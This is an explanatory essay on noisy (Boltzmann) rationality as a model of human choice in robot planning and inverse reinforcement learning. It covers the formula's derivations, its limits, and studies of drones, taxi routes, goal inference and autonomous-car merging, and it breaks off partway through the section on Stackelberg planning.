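# Noisy rationality as a model of human behaviour in robot planning, and where it fails

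## What it means to call people noisily rational

Noisy rationality is the assumption that someone with several options will probably take the best one, will fairly often take one that is nearly as good, and will hardly ever take a terrible one. Roboticists use it to predict what the people around a robot will do, and to infer what they want from their behaviour. Many papers call it Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose distribution has the same mathematical form.

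*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses a small quadcopter that has to cross a room while someone walks through it. The drone plans at speeds of up to 0.25 metres per second and the person walks at about 1 metre per second, so the drone can't rely on waiting to see where she goes and then getting out of the way. It has to predict her next few steps. The part of its software that makes the prediction is its *human model*.

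The model starts from a *reward function*, a rule that assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. For a person walking across a room, the reward is minus the distance she covers on the way to her goal, so a short path scores higher than a long one. A *trajectory* is her whole path, with every position and step in order. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as the probability that she steps forward or left from a given spot.

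A reward function alone does not predict what a person will do. Noisy rationality turns a preference, such as wanting a short path, into probabilities for the person's next step. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) already used this approach for people walking. It assumed that they move efficiently towards a destination, and it let a robot weigh its own travel time against getting in their way.

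### The trouble with perfect choice

The simplest way to complete the model is to assume that people always take the option with the highest reward. Designers of earlier robots did this, modelling people as if people were robots too (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020, *When Humans Aren't Optimal*). The assumption is obviously false, as most modelling assumptions are, but its effect on the arithmetic is a more serious problem.

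A perfect chooser takes the best option with probability one and every other option with probability zero. Suppose the drone's software models the walker this way and considers two places she might be heading for, the door and the window. She is going to the door, but she sidesteps a chair that the drone's sensors have missed, and the sidestep is not on the shortest path to either place. The software then revises its probabilities using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each destination by the probability of the observation given that destination, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The sidestep has probability zero under both destinations, so both products are zero and cannot be rescaled. This leaves the drone with no estimate of where she is going.

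The error can also be harder to notice. If the sidestep happens to lie on the shortest path to the window, the drone becomes certain that the person is going there and gives the door, the true destination, a probability of zero. No later evidence can raise that probability, because each update only multiplies the existing value.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put the same point in terms of constraints. If the person is a perfect chooser, the robot can infer from each choice that the true reward function rates the chosen option at least as high as every alternative. If someone takes the left path on Monday and the right path on Tuesday, the robot must then conclude that the two paths are rated exactly equal, even if the person switched on a whim. A looser assumption can also cause problems. Masters and Sardina, in *Goal Recognition for Rational and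 Irrational Agents*, studied programs that infer an agent's goal by assuming more or less optimal behaviour, and found that the leading ones gave counter-intuitive results when the agent was only slightly suboptimal.

### The choice formula

Noisy rationality replaces the zeros with small numbers. The probability that a person picks option *a* is

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a′))

Here R(a) is the reward of option a, exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x, and the sum in the denominator runs over the *choice set*, all the options the person is assumed to be choosing among. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. β is the *rationality coefficient*, which sets how strongly reward drives choice. Papers use different letters for it, and Kwon and colleagues use θ.

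Suppose a person can walk to work by a 10-minute route or a 12-minute route, and her reward is the negative of the time in minutes, so −10 or −12. With β = 0.5, the exponential is exp(−5), about 0.0067, for the shorter route and exp(−6), about 0.0025, for the longer one. The probability that she takes the shorter route is therefore 0.0067/0.0092, or about 73%. With β = 2 it is about 98%. With β = 0, both exponentials equal 1, so reward has no effect and each route has a probability of 50%. As β grows without limit, the probability of the shorter route approaches 100%, which is perfect choice.

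The odds in favour of the better of two options are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. At β = 0.5, a gap of two minutes gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of ten minutes gives about 148 to 1. The formula is attractive because it makes large mistakes much rarer than small ones without needing a separate rule. But it also gives a choice between 10 and 12 minutes exactly the same odds as a choice between 100 and 102, which seems less natural, because many people who would notice the difference on a short walk would not care about it on a long one.

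The value of β can only be interpreted if the units of reward are known. If the routes are measured in seconds instead of minutes, the same behaviour requires a β sixty times smaller. A coefficient fitted in one experiment therefore cannot simply be reused in another. Some papers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to one, so the scale of the reward function determines how noisy the modelled choices are.

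The "options" can be whole trajectories, in which case R is the total reward along the path. They can also be single steps, and then R is usually replaced by the *value* of the step, which is its immediate reward plus the most the person could still collect afterwards. Fisac and colleagues do this for their walker. The value of a step is minus its length, minus the straight-line distance that remains after it. If she is three metres from the door and can step one metre in any of four directions, a step straight ahead has value −3, a step to either side about −4.16, and a step backwards −5. At β = 1 the formula gives about 57% to the step ahead, 18% to each side and 8% to the step back. At β = 3 the step ahead gets 94% and the step back about 0.2%. Her policy is the set of these probabilities for every position in the room.

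Recent work still builds on the formula, sometimes applying it at more than one level. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), on robots that learn a task from a few demonstrations, applies it both to the demonstrator's choice of plan and to how well they carry it out, with a separate coefficient for each.

### What the formula allows and what it forbids

As long as β is finite, every option in the choice set has a nonzero probability, so the robot can still update its beliefs if the walker steps backwards or the commuter takes the 12-minute route. This doesn't hold for options the designer left out of the choice set, which still have zero probability.

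Noisy rationality never makes a worse option more likely than a better one. As Kwon and colleagues point out, when β is zero or above, the model can at most make all options equally likely. If seven in ten commuters take the longer, 12-minute route, no such value of β reproduces that, and the best fit gives each route an equal chance. The modeller can still fit these choices by changing the reward function, perhaps because the longer route runs through a park and people like parks. Sometimes this explanation is right, but some such change is nearly always possible, which makes noisy rationality hard to refute from choices alone. Effective tests require the experimenter to fix the reward in advance, for instance with money or points.

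The third restriction is that the formula allows only *random errors*, which are drawn afresh each time, and not *systematic errors*, which recur in the same direction. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, derive this for choices among trajectories. They show that once the current state and the reward function are known, a person's earlier actions add nothing to the prediction of the next one. In their example, a commuter can take route A, B or C, and takes A for four days although B is the best. On the fifth day the model still predicts B with the same probability as on the first.

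In the two-route example with β = 0.5, the longer route has a 27% chance of being chosen on any one day, so the chance of it being chosen four days in a row is about 1 in 190. Four days in a row would look like a habit to a neighbour, but under the model it is a coincidence, and the longer route still has a 27% chance on day five.

In this model, a person's errors also do not fade with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the formula describes an inability to optimise the true reward, not learning or exploration. To represent someone who is still finding out which route is quicker, the paper has to add the assumption that the person's estimate of the reward approaches the truth over time.

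### Running the model forward and backward

Robots use the formula to predict what people will do and to infer what they want. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) note in *LESS is More* that both tasks require a model of how people behave given what they want.

When the robot uses the model forward, it takes the reward function as known and predicts what the person will do. At β = 0.5, a delivery robot near the two routes should expect the commuter to take the shorter one with probability 73%, and should plan for the 27% chance that she takes the longer one. How cautious this makes the robot depends on how much risk its designers accept. Fisac and colleagues had their drone keep the probability of a collision under 1%. A delivery robot that had to be 99% sure of avoiding the commuter could not block even the longer route at β = 2, because she would still take it with probability 1.8%.

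The robot can use the formula backward to infer the reward or goal behind a choice it sees. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns, and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may have finished an errand such as posting a letter, or she may be heading erratically for the same place as before, which the formula represents as a low β. People sort through explanations like these without effort, and Bayes' rule lets a machine do something similar.

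In the commuter example, the robot may not know whether she is in a hurry or likes the park on the longer route. If she is in a hurry, the rewards are −10 for the shorter route and −12 for the longer one, as before. If she likes the park, it is worth four minutes to her, so the longer route has reward −8, two more than the shorter one. The robot starts at 50% for each possibility, then sees her take the longer route. At β = 0.5, a park lover takes that route with probability 73% and a hurried person with probability 27%, so after rescaling, the robot assigns 73% probability to her being a park lover. If it had started by assuming that only one commuter in ten likes the park, the same observation would have raised that probability from 10% to about 23%.

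The rationality coefficient, β, sets how much the robot infers from a single choice. At β = 2, seeing the person walk through the park once raises its confidence from 50% to 98%. At β = 0, it learns nothing however long it watches, because a person who chooses at random reveals no preference. According to Baker and colleagues, a high β fits direct paths very well but noisy paths very poorly, while a low β fits most paths moderately well but none closely.

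The robot then uses the inferred reward to predict her next choice. With 73% on the park lover and 27% on the hurried commuter, it takes a weighted average of the two forecasts and gets about 61% for the longer route tomorrow. Past behaviour affects this prediction only because the reward was uncertain. A habit can therefore mislead the robot. If she walks through the park for four days because she has never tried the other street, the robot ends up 98% sure that she loves parks. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) notes more generally that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference under noisy rationality.

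There is some evidence that people reason backward in roughly this way. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, and stopped each animation partway to ask which goal the dot was heading for. The maze had a wall that was solid in some versions and had a gap in others. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, participants gave a lower probability to the goal just behind it, since a dot heading there would have used the gap. Their inference therefore depended on the path the dot could have taken as well as the one it took, and the formula accounts for such alternatives in its denominator. This small study of moving dots can't establish how people infer each other's goals in a kitchen or on a road.

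*Inverse reinforcement learning* works out a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets out the Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. It favours reward functions under which the person's actions had higher value than the alternatives. The usual method calculates the probability of a series of actions by multiplying together the probabilities of the individual actions. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that this requires assuming the person's actions are independent of each other, given the values. This assumption again rules out systematic error.

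Real problems are much bigger than a choice between two commuters. The candidate reward functions may form a continuous range, with weights on features such as speed, comfort and distance from obstacles, and the choice set for a demonstration is every trajectory the person could have shown. Jeon and colleagues observe that exact inference is often intractable in such cases, so researchers approximate it or settle for the single reward function that fits best.

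The same authors extend the idea beyond demonstrations. A person who switches a robot off has chosen stopping it over letting it carry on, which is evidence that stopping had the higher reward. A person who picks one of two trajectories has also made a choice between two options. Developers train language models on similar comparisons between pairs of answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), noisy rationality is still the standard model for these comparisons, usually with a fixed β.

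### Two agents who react to each other

So far we have assumed that the person moves as if the robot were not there. Fisac and colleagues make this assumption for their drone, and it may be good enough for a small machine that keeps out of the way. It is a bad assumption for a car merging into traffic, because the driver behind will brake.

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes interaction between a person and a robot as a two-player game. The state of the game includes the world, the robot and the person. Each player has a reward function that depends on the state and on both players' actions, and tries to get a high total reward over some period of time. The two reward functions may differ, and neither player necessarily knows the other's.

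One could now predict the person by solving the game, which means finding an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither player would gain by changing only their own. Dragan gives three reasons against this. First, the computation is intractable. Second, when the two reward functions differ, the game has many equilibria, and a robot that found them all would still not know which one the person had in mind. At a merge, for example, "I go and you yield" and "you go and I yield" can both be equilibria. Third, people do not make everyday decisions by solving games. I think the third reason is the most fundamental, since faster computers would not help with it.

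Roboticists have put simpler stand-ins in place of the full game:

- The *perfect collaborator* has the same reward function as the robot and follows the best joint plan for both of them.
- The *short-sighted collaborator* also shares the robot's reward, but takes whatever action looks best right now.
- The *best responder* has a separate reward function, treats the robot's plan as fixed, and picks the plan that is best for themselves given that.

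Even the crudest of these models can be useful if the robot keeps revising its plan. Dragan summarises an online study in which 234 people each worked with a robot avatar on travelling-salesman problems, which involve visiting a set of points as quickly as possible. One version of the robot computed the best joint plan at the start and followed its own part throughout. Another also assumed a perfect collaborator but recomputed the joint plan every time the person reached a target, and teams with this robot finished significantly faster. Teams did better still with a third version, which used Bayes' rule and an assumption of approximate rationality to guess the person's next target, so that it could replan before the person got there.

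All the stand-ins on the list assume the person picks the exact best action by some standard, so on their own they give every other action zero probability. Dragan brings the noise back when the robot has to learn the person's reward. She treats a human trajectory as more likely the higher its total reward, given what the robot is doing, and uses this to update the robot's beliefs. If a robot car merges and another driver brakes or speeds up, either reaction reveals something about what the driver wants, but the robot can interpret it only because the calculation includes its own move.

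Designers still avoid assuming that people solve the game. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sketches a model of human behaviour that does not require people to have correct beliefs about each other, as an equilibrium would. With some probability the person follows social norms out of habit, and otherwise chooses by the noisily rational formula with coefficient β.

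## Where the formula comes from and why it suits robots

Many rules make better options more likely without ruling out worse ones. For instance, a person might take the best option nine times in ten and otherwise pick at random. That rule makes an hour-long detour as likely as a two-minute one, which seems wrong, but exponentials aren't obviously the right replacement. Researchers in psychology, economics and machine learning have arrived at them from at least four starting points. The resulting formulas give the same predictions for a simple choice between two routes, but they imply different accounts of what the person is doing and what the rationality coefficient β measures.

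### Odds that ignore the other options

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from a condition on behaviour, without assuming a theory of the mind. His choice axiom holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available, a property known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. For the commuter choosing between a 10-minute and a 12-minute route, the odds at β = 0.5 are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the shorter one. If the city opens a 14-minute route, the formula gives the three routes probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The new route reduces the probabilities of the original two by the same proportion, so the odds between them are still 2.7 to 1.

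The axiom nearly determines the formula. If we pick any option as a yardstick and score every option by its odds against the yardstick, those odds are the same in every choice set, so an option's probability is always its score divided by the sum of the scores of all the available options. To relate the scores to reward, we must also assume that the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their rewards. If f(x) is the odds for a difference of x, then f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y), because odds multiply along a chain (if A is twice as likely as B, and B three times as likely as C, then A is six times as likely as C). The only smooth functions with this property are exponentials, f(x) = exp(βx).

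Here β is only the rate at which the odds grow with each unit of reward. The axiom seems reasonable for three distinct routes, but much less so when two of the options are nearly identical.

### Perfect choice with hidden extras

Economists usually derive the formula from the discrete-choice models that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. In these models, the person always picks the best option, but the observer sees only part of what makes it best. The person maximises R(a) + ε(a), where R(a) is the part the observer sees and ε(a) is the rest, such as shade on one side of the street or a bakery on the corner.

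The formula follows if each ε is an independent draw from a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/s)), where s sets the spread. Suppose option a's extra happens to equal t. Then a wins if every rival a′ has an extra below t + R(a) − R(a′). Multiplying the probabilities of those events only adds up terms inside the outer exponential, which keeps the expression simple enough to average over all values of t. The result is

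P(a) = exp(R(a)/s) / Σ exp(R(a′)/s)

which is the choice formula with β = 1/s. For the commuter at β = 0.5, the extras have a standard deviation of about 2.6 minutes. Bell-shaped noise of the ordinary, normal kind would give similar probabilities but no such tidy expression, and the tidiness is much of the Gumbel distribution's appeal.

On this account the commuter makes no mistakes, and β measures the observer's ignorance. If the robot's designers add shade and bakeries to the reward function, less is left over for ε, so β goes up even though she has not changed. A model that draws new noise every day also ignores a regularity that its own derivation suggests, since someone who likes the bakery today will probably like it tomorrow.

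### Claiming no more than the data

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn from recorded car trips. They looked for a probability distribution over routes that matched certain averages in the recordings, such as the miles of motorway or the number of left turns per trip. Many distributions can match the same averages. For example, if the commuter with three routes averages 11 minutes, she may take the 10-minute and 12-minute routes equally often, or take the 10-minute route three days in four and the 14-minute route on the fourth.

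Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest *entropy*, −Σ P(a) log P(a), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. For the commuter it gives 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. To find it in general, one maximises entropy while holding the average reward fixed. Lagrange's method adds this constraint to the objective with a weight β. Setting the derivative for each option to zero then gives log P(a) = βR(a) + a constant, which is the choice formula again. An average of 11 minutes gives a β of about 0.42, and an average closer to 10 would give a higher one, so β reflects how good the observed choices were on average. When the modeller matches several features at once, each gets its own weight, and these weights define the reward function without a separate β.

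The method can also be defended by its performance in the worst case. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if an adversary could pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy guess would minimise the expected loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. This supports maximum entropy as a way to guess, but it gives no reason to expect real commuters to spread their choices evenly.

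### Paying for thought

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) argue that a good decision-maker has to weigh the quality of a choice against the effort of making it. Their example is an antelope that would be eaten before it finished working out every possible escape route. In their model, the decision-maker starts with default probabilities P₀(a), which stand for habit or first impulse, and moving away from them takes effort.

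They derive the price from three conditions. The cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, it adds up over successive steps, and it is higher for less probable events. Only a multiple of −log(probability) satisfies all three. The physical analogy is a piston that squeezes a gas molecule into part of a box, where the work also grows with the logarithm of the compression. The person then picks the probabilities P(a) that maximise

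Σ P(a)R(a) − (1/β) Σ P(a) log(P(a)/P₀(a))

and the solution is P(a) proportional to P₀(a) exp(βR(a)). In this version 1/β is the price of information in units of reward.

Suppose the commuter starts from an even split between the 10-minute and 12-minute routes, with β = 0.5. Making sure she takes the shorter route would save her one minute on average compared with tossing a coin, but the thinking would take effort equivalent to 1.39 minutes. It is therefore sensible for her to be a bit careless and settle for a 73% chance of the shorter route, which saves 0.46 minutes for effort equivalent to 0.22 minutes.

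With equal defaults, this is ordinary noisy rationality. But if habit puts 90% on the longer route, she still takes it 77% of the time at β = 0.5. Reward outweighs habit only at higher β (at β = 2, she takes the shorter route 86% of the time). Ortega and Braun's version can therefore make a worse option more likely than a better one, which the plain formula cannot do, but the modeller has to specify a habit for every option. At β = 0, the person now acts on habit, which may look nothing like choosing at random.

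### One number with four meanings

Suppose a robot finds that the commuter's β has dropped from 2 to 0.5 in a week. Under Luce's axiom, the drop means only that her odds of choosing each route are closer to even. In McFadden's models, it means that something the robot can't observe now matters more to her, perhaps roadworks or a friend on the other street. Under maximum entropy, it means that her average trip has become longer. If the formula is derived from the effort of thinking, she may be tired or rushed.

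A helpful robot would respond differently in each case, for example by looking for the missing feature or by giving her more time. Data on one repeated choice won't show which case applies, because the derivations all predict the same percentages when the defaults are equal. Ortega and Braun point out that their formula can serve as a principle of estimation or as a theory of limited decision-makers. Roboticists tend towards the second reading. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) describe β in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* as how diligent they expect the person to be. That fits the idea that thinking takes effort, but it would be an odd way to describe a perfectly rational person whose liking for bakeries is the missing feature.

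### From single choices to sequences

Applying the formula to whole paths can give a different answer from applying it to each step. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths from A to B, where paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch before they split and path 3 leaves A separately. Weighting whole paths gives each a probability of one third. If the person instead chooses at each fork by comparing the best reward still available in each direction, the fork at A is a tie, so path 3 gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. These percentages can also change for the journey back from B to A, because the forks come in a different order.

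The *soft Bellman equations* give a step-by-step rule that agrees with the weighting of whole paths. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in state s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the states the action might lead to. A program starts at the last step, where Q is just r, and works backwards one step at a time. The ordinary Bellman equations, which planners use to find the best policy, take the largest Q instead of the logarithm of a sum.

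For the commuter's two routes at β = 0.5, the soft value is −9.37, slightly better than the −10 of her best route. The extra 0.63 comes from having a choice. The same effect resolves the puzzle at A. The stretch that leads to two equally good paths gets an extra (1/β) log 2, which makes it twice as likely to be chosen as path 3. It has two thirds of the probability, split equally between its two paths, so each of the three paths has a probability of one third. The program never has to list the paths, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the trip.

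### When outcomes depend on luck

The two approaches differ again when outcomes depend partly on chance. The obvious way to extend path weighting is to multiply each path's exp(βR) by the probability of the chance events along it. Ziebart and colleagues did this in 2008 as an approximation, assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

Suppose the commuter can drive along a road that always takes 10 minutes, or over a level crossing that takes 4 minutes if the barrier is up and 30 if it is down. Each is equally likely, so the crossing takes 17 minutes on average. At β = 0.5 the road has weight exp(−5), about 0.0067. The crossing with the barrier up has weight 0.5 × exp(−2), about 0.068, and with the barrier down its weight is practically zero. The model therefore predicts that she takes the crossing 91% of the time. It gives the crossing the same weight as a trip that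 always takes 5.4 minutes. It also implies that when she drives to the crossing she will almost certainly find the barrier up, although the actual chance is 50%.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the error to a hidden assumption that the person can change the world's probabilities as well as their own actions, subject to a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. Anyone who could do this would remove the unlucky outcomes. Holding the world's probabilities fixed and letting only the person's policy vary corrects the error. This leads to the soft Bellman equations above, which average over outcomes before taking any exponentials. The crossing is then worth −17 and the road −10, so the odds are about 33 to 1 in favour of the road, and the predicted share of the crossing falls from 91% to 3%.

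*Maximum causal entropy*, which Ziebart proposed in 2010, provides a separate justification for this remedy. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a whole trajectory into one part from the world's randomness and another from the person's choices. A model that maximises the total treats people as more likely to head towards unpredictable outcomes, because these add what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". Causal entropy counts only the choices. It adds up the entropy of each action given the state at that moment, so the person's decision at the junction cannot depend on what the barrier does later. Maximising causal entropy while matching the recorded averages gives the soft Bellman equations, and the old and new methods agree when the world is deterministic.

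The mistake would also distort the robot's inferences about people's preferences. A robot that used path weighting and saw the commuter keep to the road might conclude that she particularly dislikes level crossings, when she is only avoiding a bad gamble. The repaired model still assumes that people value a gamble at its average, a psychological claim that cannot be verified by mathematics alone.

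### Noisy players in a game

In 1995, the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced *quantal response equilibrium*, which applies the choice formula to two people who react to each other. Each player follows the formula, using the average reward of each option over what the other player might do, and has correct beliefs about the other's probabilities. At equilibrium, putting the players' probabilities into the formula therefore gives the same probabilities back. At β = 0 both players choose at random, and as β grows, play approaches an ordinary equilibrium of the game.

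Adding noise doesn't necessarily remove Dragan's objection that a game may have several equilibria. Suppose two people reach a narrow doorway at the same moment. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes loses no time and the other loses 1 second. If both wait, each loses 2 seconds, and if both go, they bump into each other and each loses 5. At β = 0.5 there is one equilibrium, in which each person goes with probability 43%. At β = 1 there are three. In one, each person goes with probability 40%. In the other two, one person goes with probability 85% and the other with probability 4%, and these two differ only in which person is more likely to go.

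The idea has had some success outside the laboratory. Klein Teeselink and colleagues (2022) found that a version for sequential games explained contestants' high-stakes decisions well on the American television show *The Price Is Right*. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved that if the noise can take a sufficiently general form, the theory is compatible with any behaviour in a one-shot game. The theory's sharp predictions therefore depend largely on the exponential form.

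### What a robot's designer gains

When the reward function is known, only β has to be estimated. Liu and colleagues did this by fitting a noisily rational model to people's choices of which target to visit next in a single pilot experiment, and got β = 1.05.

The formula makes an unknown reward fairly easy to learn because its probabilities change smoothly with the reward function. A model of perfect choice gives mostly zeros and ones, so a small change in the reward function usually leaves the fit unchanged but occasionally changes it abruptly. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the direction in which to adjust the weights is the difference between the average features in the data and those the model predicts. If real drivers make fewer sharp left turns than the model predicts, the program lowers the weight on sharp left turns and tries again. Ziebart and colleagues show that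 when the outcome of each action is certain, this search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

They tested it on 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible moves between them, far too many to learn drivers' choices at each junction separately. The reward function used only 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and numbers of each type of turn. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained the model on a fifth of the rest, roughly 1,850 trips, and tested it on the other 7,403.

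Given a trip's start and end, the whole-path model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, against 43% for the fastest-route model. A noisily rational model that chose turn by turn shared only slightly less distance, at 77%, but the whole-path model gave the drivers' routes about 2.9 times as much probability on average. Both of these models were noisy, so comparing them mostly tests how to apply the formula to sequences. The fastest-route model differed in its reward function as well as in its lack of noise.

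The formula also transfers to new settings. If the city closes a bridge, the robot can keep the same reward function and recompute the values on the new map, whereas behaviour cloning can only copy the old actions. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) inferred an agent's goal and then used this property to predict what the agent would do after its surroundings changed. The taxi model relies on it too, since it learns one set of weights from trips to many destinations.

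All of these are conveniences for the designer. They would be just as real if people did not behave this way.

### How people judge a moving dot

Liu and colleagues took their rule for human movement from maze experiments that Baker and colleagues published in 2009. The first experiment used 99 short animations of a moving dot. The researchers told the 16 participants that the dots were intelligent aliens and asked them to judge where the dots were heading.

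Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. One assumed that the dot had a single fixed goal and pursued it noisily. Another allowed the goal to change along the way, and another allowed a stop at an intermediate subgoal. The last was a simple heuristic, that the dot wants whatever it most recently moved towards. A second experiment showed 16 people a longer path and asked what the dot had wanted at an earlier point. A third showed 23 people one or more complete paths and asked which of two new paths the same alien would take from a different start. The correlations between models and people were as follows:

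| Model of the dot's goal | Goal while it moves | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In each experiment a noisily rational model fits people's ratings very closely, but which model does so varies, and the plain version with a fixed goal fits worst throughout. In the first experiment, the heuristic also fits almost as well as the best model. Nearly all of its large errors came from cases where the dot's latest steps were ambiguous but its earlier path was not. If the dot had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, people still rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, while the heuristic gave them about equal ratings. In most of the animations, though, the earlier path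 made little difference.

A low fitted β may reflect a model with too few goals and have little to do with how erratic the agent is. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best at β = 0.5 because it could account for detours only as noise. The changing-goals model could account for some detours as changes of goal, and fitted best at β = 2. In the hindsight task, where the paths were much the same, the changing-goals model fitted best at β = 0.5. In the third experiment, the subgoal model fitted best at β = 5.

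The researchers designed the dots' paths themselves, so their results contain no data on how people move, which is what a robot needs to predict. The results are evidence that people *expect* others to act rationally, with some noise.

### A robot that replans

Liu and colleagues ran the travelling-salesman study that Dragan later summarised. They recruited 234 participants and analysed 196, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks and 6 because of an experimental error. Each participant played 15 layouts of five or six targets with each of three robots. Either partner could clear some of the targets alone, while others needed both at once.

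The *fixed* robot kept to its opening plan unless the plan became unworkable, for example because the person had already cleared the robot's next target. The *reactive* robot replanned after each target, and the *predictive* robot replanned while the person was still on the way to a target. For half the participants, the predictive robot had to predict the person's target from the avatar's movement. For the other half, the software gave it the target, which showed how much perfect prediction would help.

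Teams with the reactive robot finished 0.52 seconds faster per trial than teams with the fixed one. Compared with the reactive robot, the robot that guessed saved another 0.47 seconds, and the robot with perfect knowledge saved 0.69 seconds. So about half of the guessing robot's advantage over the fixed one came from replanning after each target, which requires no model of noisy choice. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the reactive robot 0.72 points above the fixed one, and the guessing robot another 0.91 points higher.

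The robot guessed the wrong target 27% of the time on average, and 41% of the time on the hardest layout. The guesses were still useful, probably because they kept the partners out of each other's way. The person and the robot went for the same single-person target 18.1% of the time with the fixed robot, 14.6% with the reactive one and 8.6% with the one that guessed.

The study is a weaker test of noisy rationality than it may appear, because participants only clicked on a target and the software then moved their avatar along a preset curve. Liu and colleagues made the curve bend away from the target at first so that the robot would sometimes guess wrong. So the robot interpreted movements that the experimenters had designed, much as Baker's participants did. Every robot also assumed that the person would follow the best joint plan after the current target, which people often don't do. Liu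 and colleagues suggest that this did little harm because the robot corrected its plan quickly.

If they are right, frequent replanning can hide a poor human model as well as compensate for it. A wrong guess on a screen wastes a fraction of a second and the robot can correct it at the next step, but a car that has already pulled into a gap has much less room to correct a mistake.

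## A car that plans around another driver's response

Suppose an automated car needs to move into the left lane of a busy motorway, and a woman is driving in that lane a little way behind it. If the car's software treats her as an obstacle moving at constant speed, the car finds no gap and waits. In a steady stream of traffic, it may wait a very long time. Human drivers get in because the person behind usually slows down a little.

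Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that relies on this reaction. It predicts how the driver will respond to each manoeuvre the car might make and picks the manoeuvre with the most useful response. It treats the driver as a best responder.

### Learning a driver's reward

The planner first needs a reward function for human drivers. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the method in full and defines the reward at each moment as a weighted sum of five features: the distance to the edges of the road, the distance to the middle of the lane, the difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, whether the car points along the road, and how close it is to another car. The last is a bell-shaped penalty that stretches along the other car's direction of travel, so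 the penalty is larger ten metres behind a car than ten metres to its side.

To find the weights, Sadigh recorded one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. The program then searched for the weights that made this driving most probable under noisy rationality:

P(u_H) = exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x, u_R, ũ_H)) dũ_H

Here x is the starting situation, u_R is the automated car's sequence of steering and acceleration commands, u_H is the human driver's sequence, and R_H is the driver's total reward. An integral replaces the sum in the choice formula because the choice set now contains every possible way of moving the wheel and pedals. The formula omits β, as some papers do.

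Because that integral can't be computed exactly, Sadigh uses a method by Levine and Koltun that replaces the reward near the recorded path with a quadratic approximation. The exponential of a quadratic is a bell curve, whose integral has a simple formula. This requires assuming that the driver's path was better than the paths close to it, though not necessarily the best of all.

### Predicting the reaction to each plan

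Once it has the weights, the planner solves one optimisation inside another. The inner one finds the driver's best response to a candidate plan, and the outer one finds the plan whose response suits the car best:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

R_R is the car's own reward. Economists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower reacts to it.

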